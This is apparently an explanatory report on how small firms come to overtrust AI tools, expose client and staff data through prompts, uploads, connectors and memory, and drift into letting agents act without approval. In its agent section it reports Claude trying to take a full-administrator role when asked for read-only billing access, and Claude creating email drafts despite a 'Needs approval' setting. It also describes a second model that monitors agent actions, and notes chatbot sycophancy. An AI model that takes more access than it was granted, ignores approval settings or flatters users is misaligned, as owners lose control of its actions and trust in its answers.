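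Experiments with language models give some reason to doubt that trust builds up over a run of good results. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports several experiments in which people gave an answer and a model then tried to change their minds. In one of them, people followed the model 83% of the time in the first trial. The researchers had planned in advance to test whether reliance on a helpful model would grow, and found only a modest and statistically marginal increase, though there was little room for growth from 83%.

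The same paper found that a consistently unhelpful model still persuaded participants 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer. In the final trials of two other experiments, participants got no feedback on whether the model was right. Models changed their minds 89% of the time in the experiment where participants started with low confidence, and 44% of the time in the one where they started with high confidence. The administrator is confident about emails but unsure about sick pay, so she may be more easily persuaded about sick pay, where she is less able to check the answer.

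If this holds in offices, good results may preserve existing trust more than they build it. The administrator may have trusted the chatbot almost as much in her first week as she did at midsummer, by which time she was asking it for a wider range of things. If her trust started high rather than rising gradually, a warning would have been most useful before she started using the chatbot.

These experiments are short, though, and months of use may have different effects. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) summarises the research on repeated use. In one study, people made a series of legal decisions, and their trust changed with the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation it gave and the timing of its errors. Another study found that experts came to trust an AI over time even though they recognised its flaws. So trust can rise with use, at least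 among people who start with little.

### Fluent, confident and agreeable answers

A person who explains sick pay clearly usually knows the rules, so clear writing is reasonable evidence of competence. Clear writing from a chatbot is much weaker evidence, because a chatbot writes just as fluently when it is wrong.

Kuhn and colleagues argue that fluent text also affects how people judge their own understanding. When an explanation is easy to read, the reader feels she has understood it, so she doesn't stop to ask whether she could reconstruct or defend it. She may therefore not check an answer even if she has no particular faith in the tool. They offer this as a hypothesis, based mostly on research with students.

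A confident tone probably matters too. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises controlled experiments in which expressions of uncertainty changed how far people relied on a model's answer. Other cues had mixed effects. Visible sources may help people recognise wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust even when they barely support the claim. Explanations can make people rely on an AI more without improving their decisions. So an administrator who asks the chatbot for its reasons or a source may become more convinced but no better informed, unless she opens and reads the source.

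Language models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* warns that people may take such answers as definitive, particularly when the answers match their existing beliefs. If a firm's owner asks, "This client doesn't need to register for VAT yet, does it?" and the chatbot agrees, he feels he has a second opinion even though the chatbot may only have repeated his own. Wheeler and colleagues cite research suggesting that sycophancy is hard to separate from a pleasant manner, since training models to be warmer also made them less reliable and more sycophantic.

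It is unclear how much fluency, tone and agreement each add. The unhelpful model's 61% success rate measures the effect of persuasive text as a whole. To separate them, researchers would have to give people the same wrong answer in versions that differ in only one of these features.

### Many owners say they distrust AI

There is a serious case that small firms trust AI too little. Bluevine (2026), an American banking platform for small businesses, published a survey from 7 to 9 April 2026 of 942 owners and financial decision-makers at firms with 2 to 249 employees and up to $5 million in annual revenue. Only 22% were completely confident that AI could do low-level tasks, such as writing emails or filtering customer inquiries, without human supervision. When asked what kept them from using AI more deeply, 33% mentioned data security and 31% said they distrusted its accuracy.

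Other surveys are consistent with this. Simply Business (2026) surveyed 1,047 American owners and reports that 62% had started using AI, but describes them as keeping people in charge of finances and customer trust. According to Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026), 76% of small businesses used AI but only 14% had fully integrated it into their core operations. U.S. Bank's *2026 Small Business Owner Perspective Survey* (2026) found that 75% used AI, and comments that adoption doesn't guarantee trust.

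Experiments also suggest that people may trust AI too little. Players in the Bauer experiment would have earned more by following the system more often. Wheeler and colleagues cite older research in which people became reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperformed humans. If owners behave like this, a warning about overtrust could do harm by discouraging people who already use AI too little.

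However, the Bluevine result is weaker evidence of distrust than it looks, because the question did not separate owners with mild reservations from those who wouldn't use AI for email at all. An owner who thinks AI handles simple emails correctly 98% of the time might well say he is not "completely confident" in leaving it unsupervised. He would then be among the other 78%, who, according to Bluevine's press release, "still don't trust AI to perform basic tasks".

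It is also unclear whether distrust is growing. Bluevine reports that concern about data security rose from 23% in 2025 to 33% in 2026. But AlbanyCEO's *Some SMBs See AI as a Tool, Not a Threat to Jobs* (2025) presents the earlier figure as being about owners' top worries when considering AI for financial tasks, while the later one was about barriers to using AI more deeply. Owners could evidently give several answers in 2026, since the percentages add up to more than 100%. The 2025 sample was also limited to firms with fewer than 100 employees.

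Owners who doubt AI still use it. In the same Bluevine survey, 74% were using or testing AI tools, 33% used them regularly in several areas of the business, and 23% used them for financial management.

### Relying on a tool while doubting it

An owner can say in a survey that he distrusts AI and still rely on it the same day. This is partly because the survey question is about AI in general, while at work he has a particular letter to write and a deadline. He may also think he is supervising the tool because he looks at each draft, although he only skims it. His answer reflects only his own view, and his staff may use the tools quite differently.

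People can misreport how much they check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, found that some participants who claimed to verify a model's output completely had accepted its summaries uncritically. They may have sincerely believed that they checked everything, if summaries didn't seem to them like output that needed checking.

Reducing trust does not necessarily reduce reliance either. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched the claims in a model's answers about academic papers with evidence from those papers. People who used it trusted the model less, but their reliance on it did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that learning a new interface in limited time may have distracted people from editing the text. With only about 26 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in reliance. Still,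 the result suggests that an owner who becomes more sceptical may not become more careful.

People can also trust a tool and still check its output. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that in many older experiments people had to accept or reject a single recommendation they could not realistically verify, while a chatbot user can look up a fact or ask again. It argues that researchers have not directly tested whether trust makes people check less in everyday chatbot use. A bookkeeper reconciles the bank statement every month without suspecting the bank, and she could check a chatbot's answers without distrusting it.

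The surveys give a rough idea of how common it is to doubt AI without checking it. In Bluevine's survey, only 22% of owners were completely confident in unsupervised AI, and in Nationwide's July survey, only 25% said their firm verified AI output before acting on it. If both figures held for the same firms, at least half would have an owner with some doubts but wouldn't verify output before acting on it. The surveys used different samples and differently worded questions, so this is only a hint.

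### Telling overtrust from other reasons for relying

A payroll clerk who sends out a chatbot's figure without checking it may overtrust the tool, or she may have skipped the check for another reason.

| Why she didn't check | What she believes about the tool's errors | What would make her check |
|---|---|---|
| Overtrust | They are rarer than they really are | Learning the true error rate |
| A reasonable gamble | Her estimate is about right, and mistakes are cheap to fix | Mistakes becoming more costly |
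| Time pressure | Her estimate may be right or even too high | More time |
| No alternative | Her estimate may be right or even too high | Someone to ask, or a source she can use |

To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to measure how often the tool is wrong on that task and ask the clerk for her own estimate. If her estimate is much too low, she overtrusts the tool. The researcher could then tell one group of clerks the true error rate, give a second group an extra hour and give a third a colleague to consult, and see which group starts checking. Several explanations may apply at once. Skipping the check can also be a reasonable gamble for the clerk but not for the employee whose wages are wrong, since he bears most of the cost and had no say in the decision.

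Records of behaviour alone can't show whether someone overtrusts a tool. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in how people copied, pasted and scrolled, and also asked about their trust after each task. Combining the two is more informative than using a questionnaire by itself, but a clerk who overtrusts the tool and one who is in a hurry may both paste its answer straight into a payslip. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes a similar limit in chat records, which show what users type next but mostly not what they believe or later decide. Data on how often people approve an agent's actions have the same limit.

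None of the owner surveys measured how accurate the tools were on the owners' own tasks, so they can't show whether small firms trust AI too much or too little. The same firm may well do both. People lose trust when they notice mistakes, and they notice most mistakes in work they know well. A bookkeeper who has caught two of a chatbot's mistakes in her ledgers may therefore distrust it with ledgers but trust it on employment law, where it has made just as many mistakes without her noticing.

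## How sensitive data builds up in AI tools

As staff trust an AI tool with harder tasks, they have to give it more information, and much of that information stays in the tool. The administrator at the invented bookkeeping firm only had to give a chatbot the email she wanted to make kinder, but when she asked about sick pay, she had to add the employee's hours, wages and dates of absence.

Sensitive data builds up in four stages, and a firm can be at several of them at once. Staff paste text into a prompt, then upload whole files, then connect the tool to mailboxes and drives. Meanwhile, the tool accumulates old chats, remembered facts and meeting transcripts.

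### Text pasted into a prompt

Someone who pastes text can at least see what she is sharing, though she may not look closely. The administrator wants one reply to sound friendlier, so she copies the whole email thread. Three messages down, the client mentions that one of his drivers is off work with depression, a detail that is not needed to reword the reply.

The administrator is probably the only person in the firm who can see the conversation, but the company that runs the chatbot also holds a copy. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, as it stood in November 2026, explains that ordinary chats stay in the user's history until she deletes them. OpenAI then schedules them for permanent removal within 30 days, unless it has already removed the user's identity from them or must keep them longer for security or legal reasons. She could instead use a temporary chat, which stays out of her history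 and which OpenAI may keep for up to 30 days for safety purposes, but she would have to remember to open one before pasting anything.

People can share data with some AI tools without pasting it in. A writing assistant that corrects text as people type, for example, has to read what they type. Infosecurity Magazine's *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* reports that one such assistant, Grammarly, accounted for 38% of data transfers from staff to AI tools in 2025, compared with 21% for ChatGPT. The figures come from the security company Zscaler, which monitors its customers' internet traffic.

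### Whole files

Uploading a whole file is easier than picking out the relevant part, but it shares far more data. Suppose a payroll clerk can't work out why one employee's overtime is wrong. Her question is about one row, but she uploads a spreadsheet with 40 rows, each containing a bank account number, and a second tab of notes on disciplinary meetings. If she considered whether to share the file, she was thinking about the overtime and not the bank details or disciplinary notes.

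An uploaded spreadsheet is visible to the same people as a pasted email. Deleting it may take an extra step, because OpenAI handles the deletion of saved files and chats separately. A clerk who deletes the conversation should check that the spreadsheet is gone too.

Expertise does not prevent such uploads. In mid-2025 the acting director of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, uploaded documents marked "For Official Use Only" to the public version of ChatGPT. According to the security company Heimdal (2026), the agency's AI policy did not stop him, but its monitoring flagged the uploads within a week. The bookkeeping firm has neither an AI policy nor monitoring, so the owner would learn of a similar upload only if somebody told him.

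### Personal and business accounts

The type of account heavily affects what happens to a pasted email or an uploaded file. The table compares personal ChatGPT accounts with ChatGPT Business, the plan a twelve-person firm would most likely buy. It draws on OpenAI's data controls page and *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, as it stood in August 2026.

| | Personal account (Free, Plus or Pro) | ChatGPT Business |
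|---|---|---|
| Use for training OpenAI's models | Yes by default, but the user can switch it off | No by default |
| How long chats last | In the history until the user deletes them | The firm may have retention rules of its own |
| What the firm's administrator can see | Nothing | Members and settings, but not automatically their private chats |
| Who can export the data or delete the account | The employee | The employee has to ask the workspace owner |
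| When the employee leaves | She keeps the account and everything in it | The firm can end her membership |

OpenAI counts its paid Plus and Pro plans as personal accounts and trains on their chats by default. An owner who lets a clerk claim £20 a month on expenses for one of these plans could easily believe that it gives the firm some protection. Mistral AI, the French company that makes the chatbot Le Chat, draws the same distinction between personal and business plans. Under its terms as of April 2026, it may train on conversations from its Free, Pro and Student plans unless the user opts out, but not on those from its Team and Enterprise plans.

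Switching off OpenAI's training setting does not delete anything. Even with it off, OpenAI may use a whole conversation for training if the user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer.

Even large companies struggle to keep staff on the right accounts. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a firm it bought that tracks what employees do with AI tools. About 47% of workplace AI conversations took place under a personal identity. Of the conversations under a work email address, 14% were on a personal plan, so an administrator who saw the address might wrongly assume that the business terms applied. Akamai goes too far in saying that AI companies were using the data in these accounts for training, since some users may have opted out.

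The two kinds of account differ most when somebody leaves. A bookkeeper who used her own account for two years takes two years of client questions with her, and the firm cannot read or delete them and may not even know they exist. If she had used ChatGPT Business, the owner could at least remove her from the workspace, but he would not automatically be able to read her chats, so he might still not know what she had shared. OpenAI's two pages cover export and deletion but not what happens to a leaver's chats, so he should find out before he removes her. Larger organisations on the Enterprise plan can give authorised administrators access to records of conversations, which makes leaks easier to trace but reduces staff privacy.

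### Connectors to mailboxes and drives

People choose each item they paste into an AI tool or upload to it, but once someone approves a connector, the tool can fetch items without further approval.

A payroll clerk at the bookkeeping firm who receives 40 emails a day, 220 working days a year, has 52,800 emails in her mailbox after six years. If 5% of them contain something sensitive, she gives the tool access to 2,640 sensitive emails with one click. Pasting them in one per working day would take her twelve years.

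An AI assistant can have access to data without reading it. When a clerk asks which clients still owe timesheets, the assistant retrieves the emails that seem relevant and leaves the rest. Some connections go further. OpenAI offers administrators a "sync", which indexes selected content before anyone asks a question. The sync can continue for other users after one person disconnects her own account.

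Connectors tend to be broad because nobody knows beforehand which files a question will need. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that designers often give agents unrestricted access, including to data that a particular request does not require. This violates the principle of least privilege, the computer security rule that a program should get only the access its task demands. The alternative is to ask the user each time, but an agent may need so many pieces of data that the user would soon tire of the questions. People are also not very good at answering them. When Wu and colleagues had 205 participants train an imaginary personal assistant to share their data, granting too much and too little access were both common. They were deciding about their own data in invented scenarios, and a clerk deciding about clients' data might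 be more or less careful.

When ChatGPT uses a connected app, it may also pass relevant parts of the conversation to the app's provider, which handles them under its own terms. A bookkeeper who connects a scheduling tool is therefore trusting a second company that the firm's owner may never have heard of.

The training rules for connectors have a gap that a small firm could easily miss. On its page about connections to Google, as of November 2026, OpenAI promises not to train its general models on data taken directly from Gmail or Google Drive. The exceptions are conversations submitted as feedback, data the user copies or uploads by hand, and data that appears in ChatGPT's response. So on a personal account with the default training setting, an email that ChatGPT reads is exempt from training, but its summary of that email may not be. Switching off the training setting closes most of this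 gap.

Disconnecting the mailbox stops future access. It does not delete the chats, files or memories in which the assistant has already used the mail.

### Files shared too widely years ago

In 2019 the owner of the bookkeeping firm, in a hurry, shared a folder of salary reviews with the whole office because the then office manager couldn't open it, and he forgot about it. This did no harm for seven years because the folder was four levels down under a dull name and nobody had a reason to look there.

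A bookkeeper might ask a newly connected assistant what the firm spends on running its payroll service. The assistant would search everything she can open, find the salary reviews, and give her an accurate answer that includes what the colleague beside her earns. This stays within her permissions, because her account could always open the folder containing the reviews. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can open only what the connected Google account can open.

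An AI assistant has the same access as its user, including any access given by mistake in the past. Before, a wrongly shared file was mostly safe because finding it took effort and curiosity. Searching by meaning makes it easy to find, even for someone looking for something else. The assistant can expose even more files if the IT supplier connects the shared drive through an administrator's account and doesn't limit what each person can retrieve.

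Fixing this mostly means going through the folders in the drive and correcting who can open them. The IT supplier and the staff would probably have to do this together. OpenAI describes a control that blocks whole shared drives from ChatGPT, but only for its Enterprise plan.

The assistant arguably helps the firm here by revealing that the salary folder had been open to all twelve people for seven years. A resentful employee could have found it with an ordinary search. The owner can now close it, but only if the bookkeeper tells him what she saw. Nobody seems to have measured how often assistants bring up such files in small firms, so the size of the problem is a guess.

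### What the tool keeps

For example, a client might email his bookkeeping firm in confidence that he plans to make six people redundant in March. A clerk then asks an AI assistant connected to her mailbox to summarise her morning's mail, and the summary copies his plan into the chat. If the assistant has a memory, a store of facts it carries between conversations, it may also note there that the client is cutting staff. Deleting the email later does not remove any copies in the chat or the assistant's memory.

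OpenAI says users or administrators must separately delete chats, saved files, the memory summary, other saved memories and indexed content. Turning memory off leaves the mailbox connected, and the memory remains even after the mailbox is disconnected. Each rule makes sense by itself, since a user who disconnects an app may want to keep her chats. Together, though, they mean that a clerk who wants to remove one fact has to know every place it might have been stored.

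Memory also moves facts between tasks. ChatGPT may use its memories to personalise an answer and, if the settings allow, may share relevant ones with a connected app. When the clerk told the assistant about the redundancies, she was thinking of that morning's mail and did not consider whether the assistant should use that fact in a letter she drafts in May.

Meeting transcripts capture things that nobody would have typed. An AI notetaker on a call records the client as well as the staff, including a client's closing remark about his business partner's divorce. People would soon have forgotten the remark, but now it is in a document that they can search and forward. These records can also become public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* describes a report by the security company DTEX that lists notetakers producing publicly accessible recordings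 and summaries among the risks of unapproved AI.

### Twelve disclosures a month

Suppose each of the twelve people in the bookkeeping firm sends a chatbot ten prompts a day, 20 days a month. If 0.5% of those 2,400 prompts contain something that should not leave the firm, there are twelve disclosures a month, an average of one per person. The owner could work in the same room for years without seeing anyone make what looks like a decision to give away client data.

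Both assumptions are invented, and the result is sensitive to them.

| Staff who send ten prompts a day | Prompts a month | Disclosures at 0.1% | At 0.5% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 0.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 1.2 | 6 | 24 |
| 12 | 2,400 | 2.4 | 12 | 48 |

The top row may be the most realistic. In Akamai's data, only 18% of employees used AI in a given week, or about two people out of twelve. The average user had 36 conversations, but the busiest 5% had at least 144 each. Akamai's customers are large companies, and a small office where everyone uses the tool could look different. Still, one or two enthusiasts probably account for most of the data that leaves a typical firm, and an owner could learn a lot by talking to them for an hour.

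The count also gives every disclosure equal weight, whether it is a prompt that names one late-paying customer or a spreadsheet with 40 people's bank details. It hardly includes disclosures made through a connector, because the clerk's question about timesheets isn't sensitive, even if the emails the assistant fetches are.

### How many people share sensitive data

The best-known figure comes from a May 2025 survey of 7,000 people in seven countries, in which 43% admitted sharing sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. CybSafe, which sells software for managing security risks from staff behaviour, and the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, reported the results in *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2025-2026* (2025).

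In the survey covered by ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*, 1,074 of the 2,521 people who used AI at work (43%) admitted sharing sensitive work information with it without their employer's knowledge. They make up about 15% of everyone surveyed. The ASIS article, like many accounts of the survey, applies the 43% to workers in general, and it gives the sample as 6,500. Half of the 1,074 had shared internal documents, 44% customer or client data, 42% financial data and 30% information about employees. So roughly one in five people who used AI at work had given it customer or client data without their employer knowing.

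Respondents reported whether they had "ever" done this, so someone who did it once counts the same as someone who does it daily. They also judged for themselves what was sensitive. The share varied by country (55% in India) and by age, from 48% of people in the two youngest working generations to 20% of baby boomers. The survey covered employees in general and gives no separate figure for small firms.

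The count of twelve disclosures a month can be roughly checked against the survey. If everyone in the bookkeeping firm sent 200 prompts a month and 0.5% were disclosures, about 95% of the staff would have disclosed something within three months. The survey's figure was far lower, at 43% over a much longer period. Twelve a month may be too high for a typical firm, a few people may make most of the disclosures, or many people may disclose things without noticing or admitting it.

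Two other surveys give quite different answers. O'Sullivan's *Startups Don't Trust AI, Yet Half are Leaking Sensitive Data* (2026) reports a survey, run with the accounting software company Sage, of more than 400 founders, owners and executives of UK startups. *Over Half of British Employees Are Currently Using 'Unapproved' AI Tools*, from KnowBe4, which sells security products, covers 300 employees of larger UK organisations.

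| Survey | Who answered | What they admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CybSafe | People who use AI at work, in seven countries | Ever sharing sensitive work information without the employer's knowledge | 43% |
| O'Sullivan | Founders and executives of UK startups | Sharing sensitive information with public AI tools in the past 30 days | 50% |
| KnowBe4 | Employees of UK organisations with 250 or more staff | Knowingly entering sensitive information despite understanding the risks | 10% |

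The wording probably explains much of the gap. Few people will admit to doing something they knew was risky, while "sensitive information" with no mention of risk or secrecy could include a sales forecast. The startup survey is the closest to small firms, but its respondents run their companies. A founder may be entitled to paste in his own forecast, so "leaking" is a strong word for it. He has less right to share his clients' data, and the survey's headline figure does not separate the two. These founders were aware of the risk, since 90% of those who used AI worried that their private information could end up training someone else's model.

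Security companies also publish counts from their own monitoring. Zscaler recorded over 410 million violations of data rules involving ChatGPT in 2025, about twice as many as the year before. A violation means that something an employee sent matched a rule, perhaps because it contained a string of digits shaped like a card number. It does not mean that an outsider read it. The bookkeeping firm cannot use the total to calculate a rate, because Zscaler counts "transactions" with AI tools, and one prompt may not equal one transaction.

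Real chat logs don't rely on people remembering or admitting what they shared. *Trust No Bot* (2024) examined WildChat, a public set of a million conversations with OpenAI's models, collected with the users' consent. The researchers used software to sort 5,000 conversations by task and sensitive topic, and had people check some of the results. They found users disclosing identifiable information about themselves and others, which is independent evidence that people do this even when the conversation will become public. But the users were members of the public, so the logs can't show how often a bookkeeper discloses a client's data.

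### Staff who hold data back

Some people in small firms do think about what they share with AI tools. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, interviewed 27 people who used AI for work at least three times a week. They came from 21 businesses with fewer than 250 staff in Kenya and Nigeria, and the interviews took place between July and October 2023. A sales and marketing lead at an import and distribution business was happy to have ChatGPT draft an email but would not give it the firm's monthly sales. The lead explained, "Our critical data, we don't give it."

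The "we" suggests a shared rule, whether or not anyone had written it down. Other participants also limited what they shared when confidentiality mattered. Some useful prompts need no confidential details. For example, a legal advocate asked how to politely tell a client that he was four months late with his fees, which the tool could answer without knowing the client's name.

This is good evidence that some people show restraint, but weak evidence of how many do. The refusal to share sales figures comes from one person. The interviewers worked for Microsoft and asked about data sensitivity, which might have led participants to present themselves as careful. The researchers relied mainly on what participants told them and did not read everyone's chats.

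The interviews also date from 2023, when these participants mostly typed or pasted text into chatbots. The sales lead could protect the monthly figures by leaving them out of a prompt. If the firm later connected an assistant to its shared drive, the assistant could reach the figures whatever the lead typed, unless its settings prevented it. So the habits that protect a firm early on may do little after it connects an assistant to its files.

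### From exposure to harm

Data is exposed when it reaches a person or company that should not have it. Exposure may lead to harm, such as a client leaving, a criminal using an employee's bank details, or a competitor learning a price. Most exposure probably causes no loss, but it can still breach the firm's legal duties. The administrator's email thread, for example, will most likely sit on a server until she deletes it, without anyone reading the line about the driver.

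Exposure seems to be common in large companies. LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI* describes a survey that the security company BlackFog commissioned in September 2026. It covered 400 people in charge of IT security at British and American companies with more than 500 staff, and nearly half reported that AI had exposed sensitive information at their organisation. In 77% of those cases the company had approved the tool, so approval evidently doesn't settle what people may put into it. Only 48% could produce records of the types of information that had left through AI tools. If companies of that size can't reconstruct what they lost, the bookkeeping firm is unlikely to manage it.

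Figures on harm are much weaker. Entrepreneur UK's *Employee AI misuse emerges as major security risk* reports a survey by IO, a business resilience company. Among cybersecurity managers whose organisations had an incident in the past year, 25% named staff misuse of AI as the main cause of the most serious one, slightly more than the 24% who named phishing. But the question included near-misses, and "misuse" covered connecting AI to a business system without approval as well as leaking data.

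SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Survey Finds Widespread AI Governance and Data Security Gaps* reports that 63% of organisations faced a consequence such as an audit finding, a contractual penalty or an investigation after an incident. Kiteworks, which sells data security software, counted AI incidents together with all other security incidents. The DTEX report puts the average yearly loss from insiders' actions at $19.5 million per organisation and attributes 53% of it to negligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes this negligence as "driven by shadow AI", but the report's main causes also include personal webmail and file-sharing sites, and it is unclear how much of the loss each caused. The average is also far more than a twelve-person firm could lose.

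None of these surveys tracks how many disclosures end in a loss, so the chance that any one disclosure does harm is unknown. At twelve a month, the bookkeeping firm makes 144 disclosures a year. If one in 10,000 leads to a loss, the firm can expect a loss about every 70 years; if one in 500 does, about every three and a half years. The owner can't tell from experience which rate is closer to the truth. By the rule of three, a year with no known loss shows only that the rate is probably below about 2%, and that assumes he would hear of every loss. He might never connect a client's departure with something a clerk pasted into a chatbot eight months earlier.

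Firms that watch their AI use more closely worry more about data leaks. Heimdal surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in the UK and the US. In UK teams with a full view of how their organisation used AI, 56% named data leaks as a top concern, compared with 27% in teams with no view of it. The first group may have seen things that the second missed, or teams that already worried about leaks may have been more likely to install monitoring.

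## How assistants come to act unwatched

A connector that lets an AI assistant read a mailbox may also let it send mail. The owner of the invented bookkeeping firm connected the assistant so that staff could find things. By winter it was writing to people who owed the clients money, and some months later it was doing so before anyone in the firm was awake. The owner had allowed this by changing a handful of settings, and after each change he saw a little less of what the assistant was doing.

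### Five steps from suggestion to schedule

| What the tool does | What moves the firm to this step | What the owner stops seeing |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests whom to chase for payment | He types a question | The invoices the tool left out |
| Drafts the reminder | He clicks "Draft" | The ledger entry behind each figure, unless he opens it |
| Sends the reminder once he approves it | He lets the connector send as well as read, then clicks "Approve" each time | The earlier messages in the thread |
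| Sends reminders under a standing approval | He clicks "Always allow", or switches on automatic sending below £200 | Each message before it goes |
| Runs on a schedule or in the background | He sets it to start at 6 a.m. every weekday | When it starts and what it is doing, unless he opens a log |

Products use different names for these settings, and some skip a step. The biggest change comes with the standing approval. The owner can read a single reminder to a late-paying café before he approves it, but when he clicks "Always allow", he approves messages that haven't been written yet.

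If the agent sends 40 reminders a week and one in a hundred goes to a customer who has already paid, about 20 reminders a year are wrong. While the owner approves each message, he has a chance to catch these mistakes. Under the standing approval, the agent makes no more mistakes than before, but customers discover all 20.

A good record with debts of up to £200 is limited evidence that automatic sending will work for debts of up to £1,000, because larger debts may be disputed more often. Raising the limit still looks like a smaller decision than turning on automatic sending, because the feature is already in use.

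A schedule also removes the moment when the owner asks for the work. If he starts the reminders himself on a Wednesday, he may remember that a client rang on Tuesday to say a customer had paid, but the 6 a.m. run goes ahead without that information. Even specialists can find background work hard to follow. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 18 software practitioners described how they handle agents' requests for permission. One reported not really being able to tell what "sub-agents", the helpers that a coding agent gives parts of a job to, were doing.

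### Prompts, standing rules and tokens

In the simplest permission system, the tool stops before each action, shows what it is about to do and waits for an answer. This protects the firm only if the person reads and understands the request, and people who see many requests tire of them.

A standing rule saves a user's answer to a permission prompt and applies it to later actions of the same kind. The more broadly the rule defines "the same kind", the more the assistant can do without asking. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, lets users write rules about which commands it may run without approval each time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026. Many of the rules allowed any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or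 send data over the internet, so a rule like this permits nearly everything. About 62% of users had either switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

If the bookkeeping firm's owner clicks "Always allow" on a request to send an email, he is probably thinking of that one email, a polite reminder. Depending on the product, his click may allow the assistant to send any email to anyone, with any attachment.

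Prompts and rules are part of the AI tool. The service it connects to, such as the mail provider or the accounting software, controls access separately, with an access token. A token is a long string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. Its scope is the list of actions the service allows the token's holder to take. The service checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request. These checks usually don't show whether the holder is a person, a script or an agent, or whether anyone in the firm approved the action.

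The scope therefore sets the limit on what an agent can do with a token, whatever the owner believes he has asked for. Suppose the owner authorises an agent to look up overdue invoices, and the IT supplier creates a token for that purpose. If the accounting software offers only one kind of token, that token may also let the agent delete invoices or change a customer's bank details.

Agents can also request more access than they need. Anthropic describes an incident in its own offices in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked the attempt.

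### Approval by another model

That check was auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic designed it to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, and to allow others without asking the user. After a block, the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

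Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the drawbacks of the main alternatives. A sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can do little damage, is safe but takes work, because someone has to configure every new capability. Users could also turn off all permission prompts, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

Auto mode did better than manual approval in Anthropic's own figures. In a test the company commissioned, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands planted among ordinary ones, far more than the human testers did. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose their own mode and another AI model graded the harm. Anthropic, which sells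 the product, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

These results are about computer commands. A second model might correctly match a reminder to the owner's request but have no record that this client has asked the firm never to send reminders to his brother-in-law. If the owner hasn't written such rules down, no automated check can apply them.

Auto mode became the default for small firms before large ones. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual Pro and Max plans and its Team plan started in auto mode unless someone had already chosen another default. Enterprise customers had to switch it on, which Anthropic said gave their administrators time to review the change. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, while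 Enterprise administrators would first get an email. A twelve-person firm on a Team plan could therefore go from approving each action to approving almost none without anyone there changing a setting. Claude Code users get a notice in the product, and an administrator who knows about the setting can choose a different default.

This doesn't necessarily make the firm less safe. If its staff were approving everything anyway, the second model may well catch more than they did. But the owner hasn't compared the two, and he may still believe that a person sees each action.

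### What the settings actually do

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems that give individual users a say, nearly all from academic papers. They also tested five commercial agents.

The 21 proposals pursue three aims. Twelve try to save users effort, for example by letting them write rules in ordinary language or by predicting what they would allow. Eleven express their rules in a formal notation that leaves little room for interpretation. Twelve enforce the rules predictably, through ordinary program code or by asking the user, rather than leaving the decision to another AI model. None fully achieves all three aims. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which matters a good deal to a firm that meant its arrangements to be temporary.

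In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner set up test accounts for the commercial agents and gave each agent a few permissions where they could. They asked the agents to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email, then tried to revoke the permissions.

| Agent | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT in ordinary chat | It asked before every action covered by a permission, and they found no way to approve in advance |
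| ChatGPT in agent mode, which operates a remote web browser | They could set no permissions for the browser, and it opened Gmail without asking |
| Claude | It sometimes created an email draft without asking, although the setting said "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork, which works on files on the user's computer | They could not withdraw access to a folder from an old session within the app |
| Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | Approval by another model was off by default, but once on it applied to every tool in the session |

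The Claude result is the most troubling for an owner who trusts the label. Michael and Roesner reproduced it at least three times and told Anthropic in July. The browser's log also recorded that the action required no approval. Creating a draft does little harm by itself, and they don't report that Claude sent anything this way. Still, a user who had chosen "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to be asked first, and the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked".

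If a bookkeeper reopens last month's Cowork session, the assistant can still read or delete files in the folder she gave it then. The old permissions seem to have lapsed because a new session starts without them. Michael and Roesner found that to revoke them, she would have to use the computer's own settings, if those allowed it, or uninstall the app.

The tests covered only two companies' products, and those products change quickly. Anthropic switched to auto mode after the main tests, so a small firm's owner would have to test their own version to know what its settings do. They could do this in an afternoon with a spare mailbox.

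### What experienced users do

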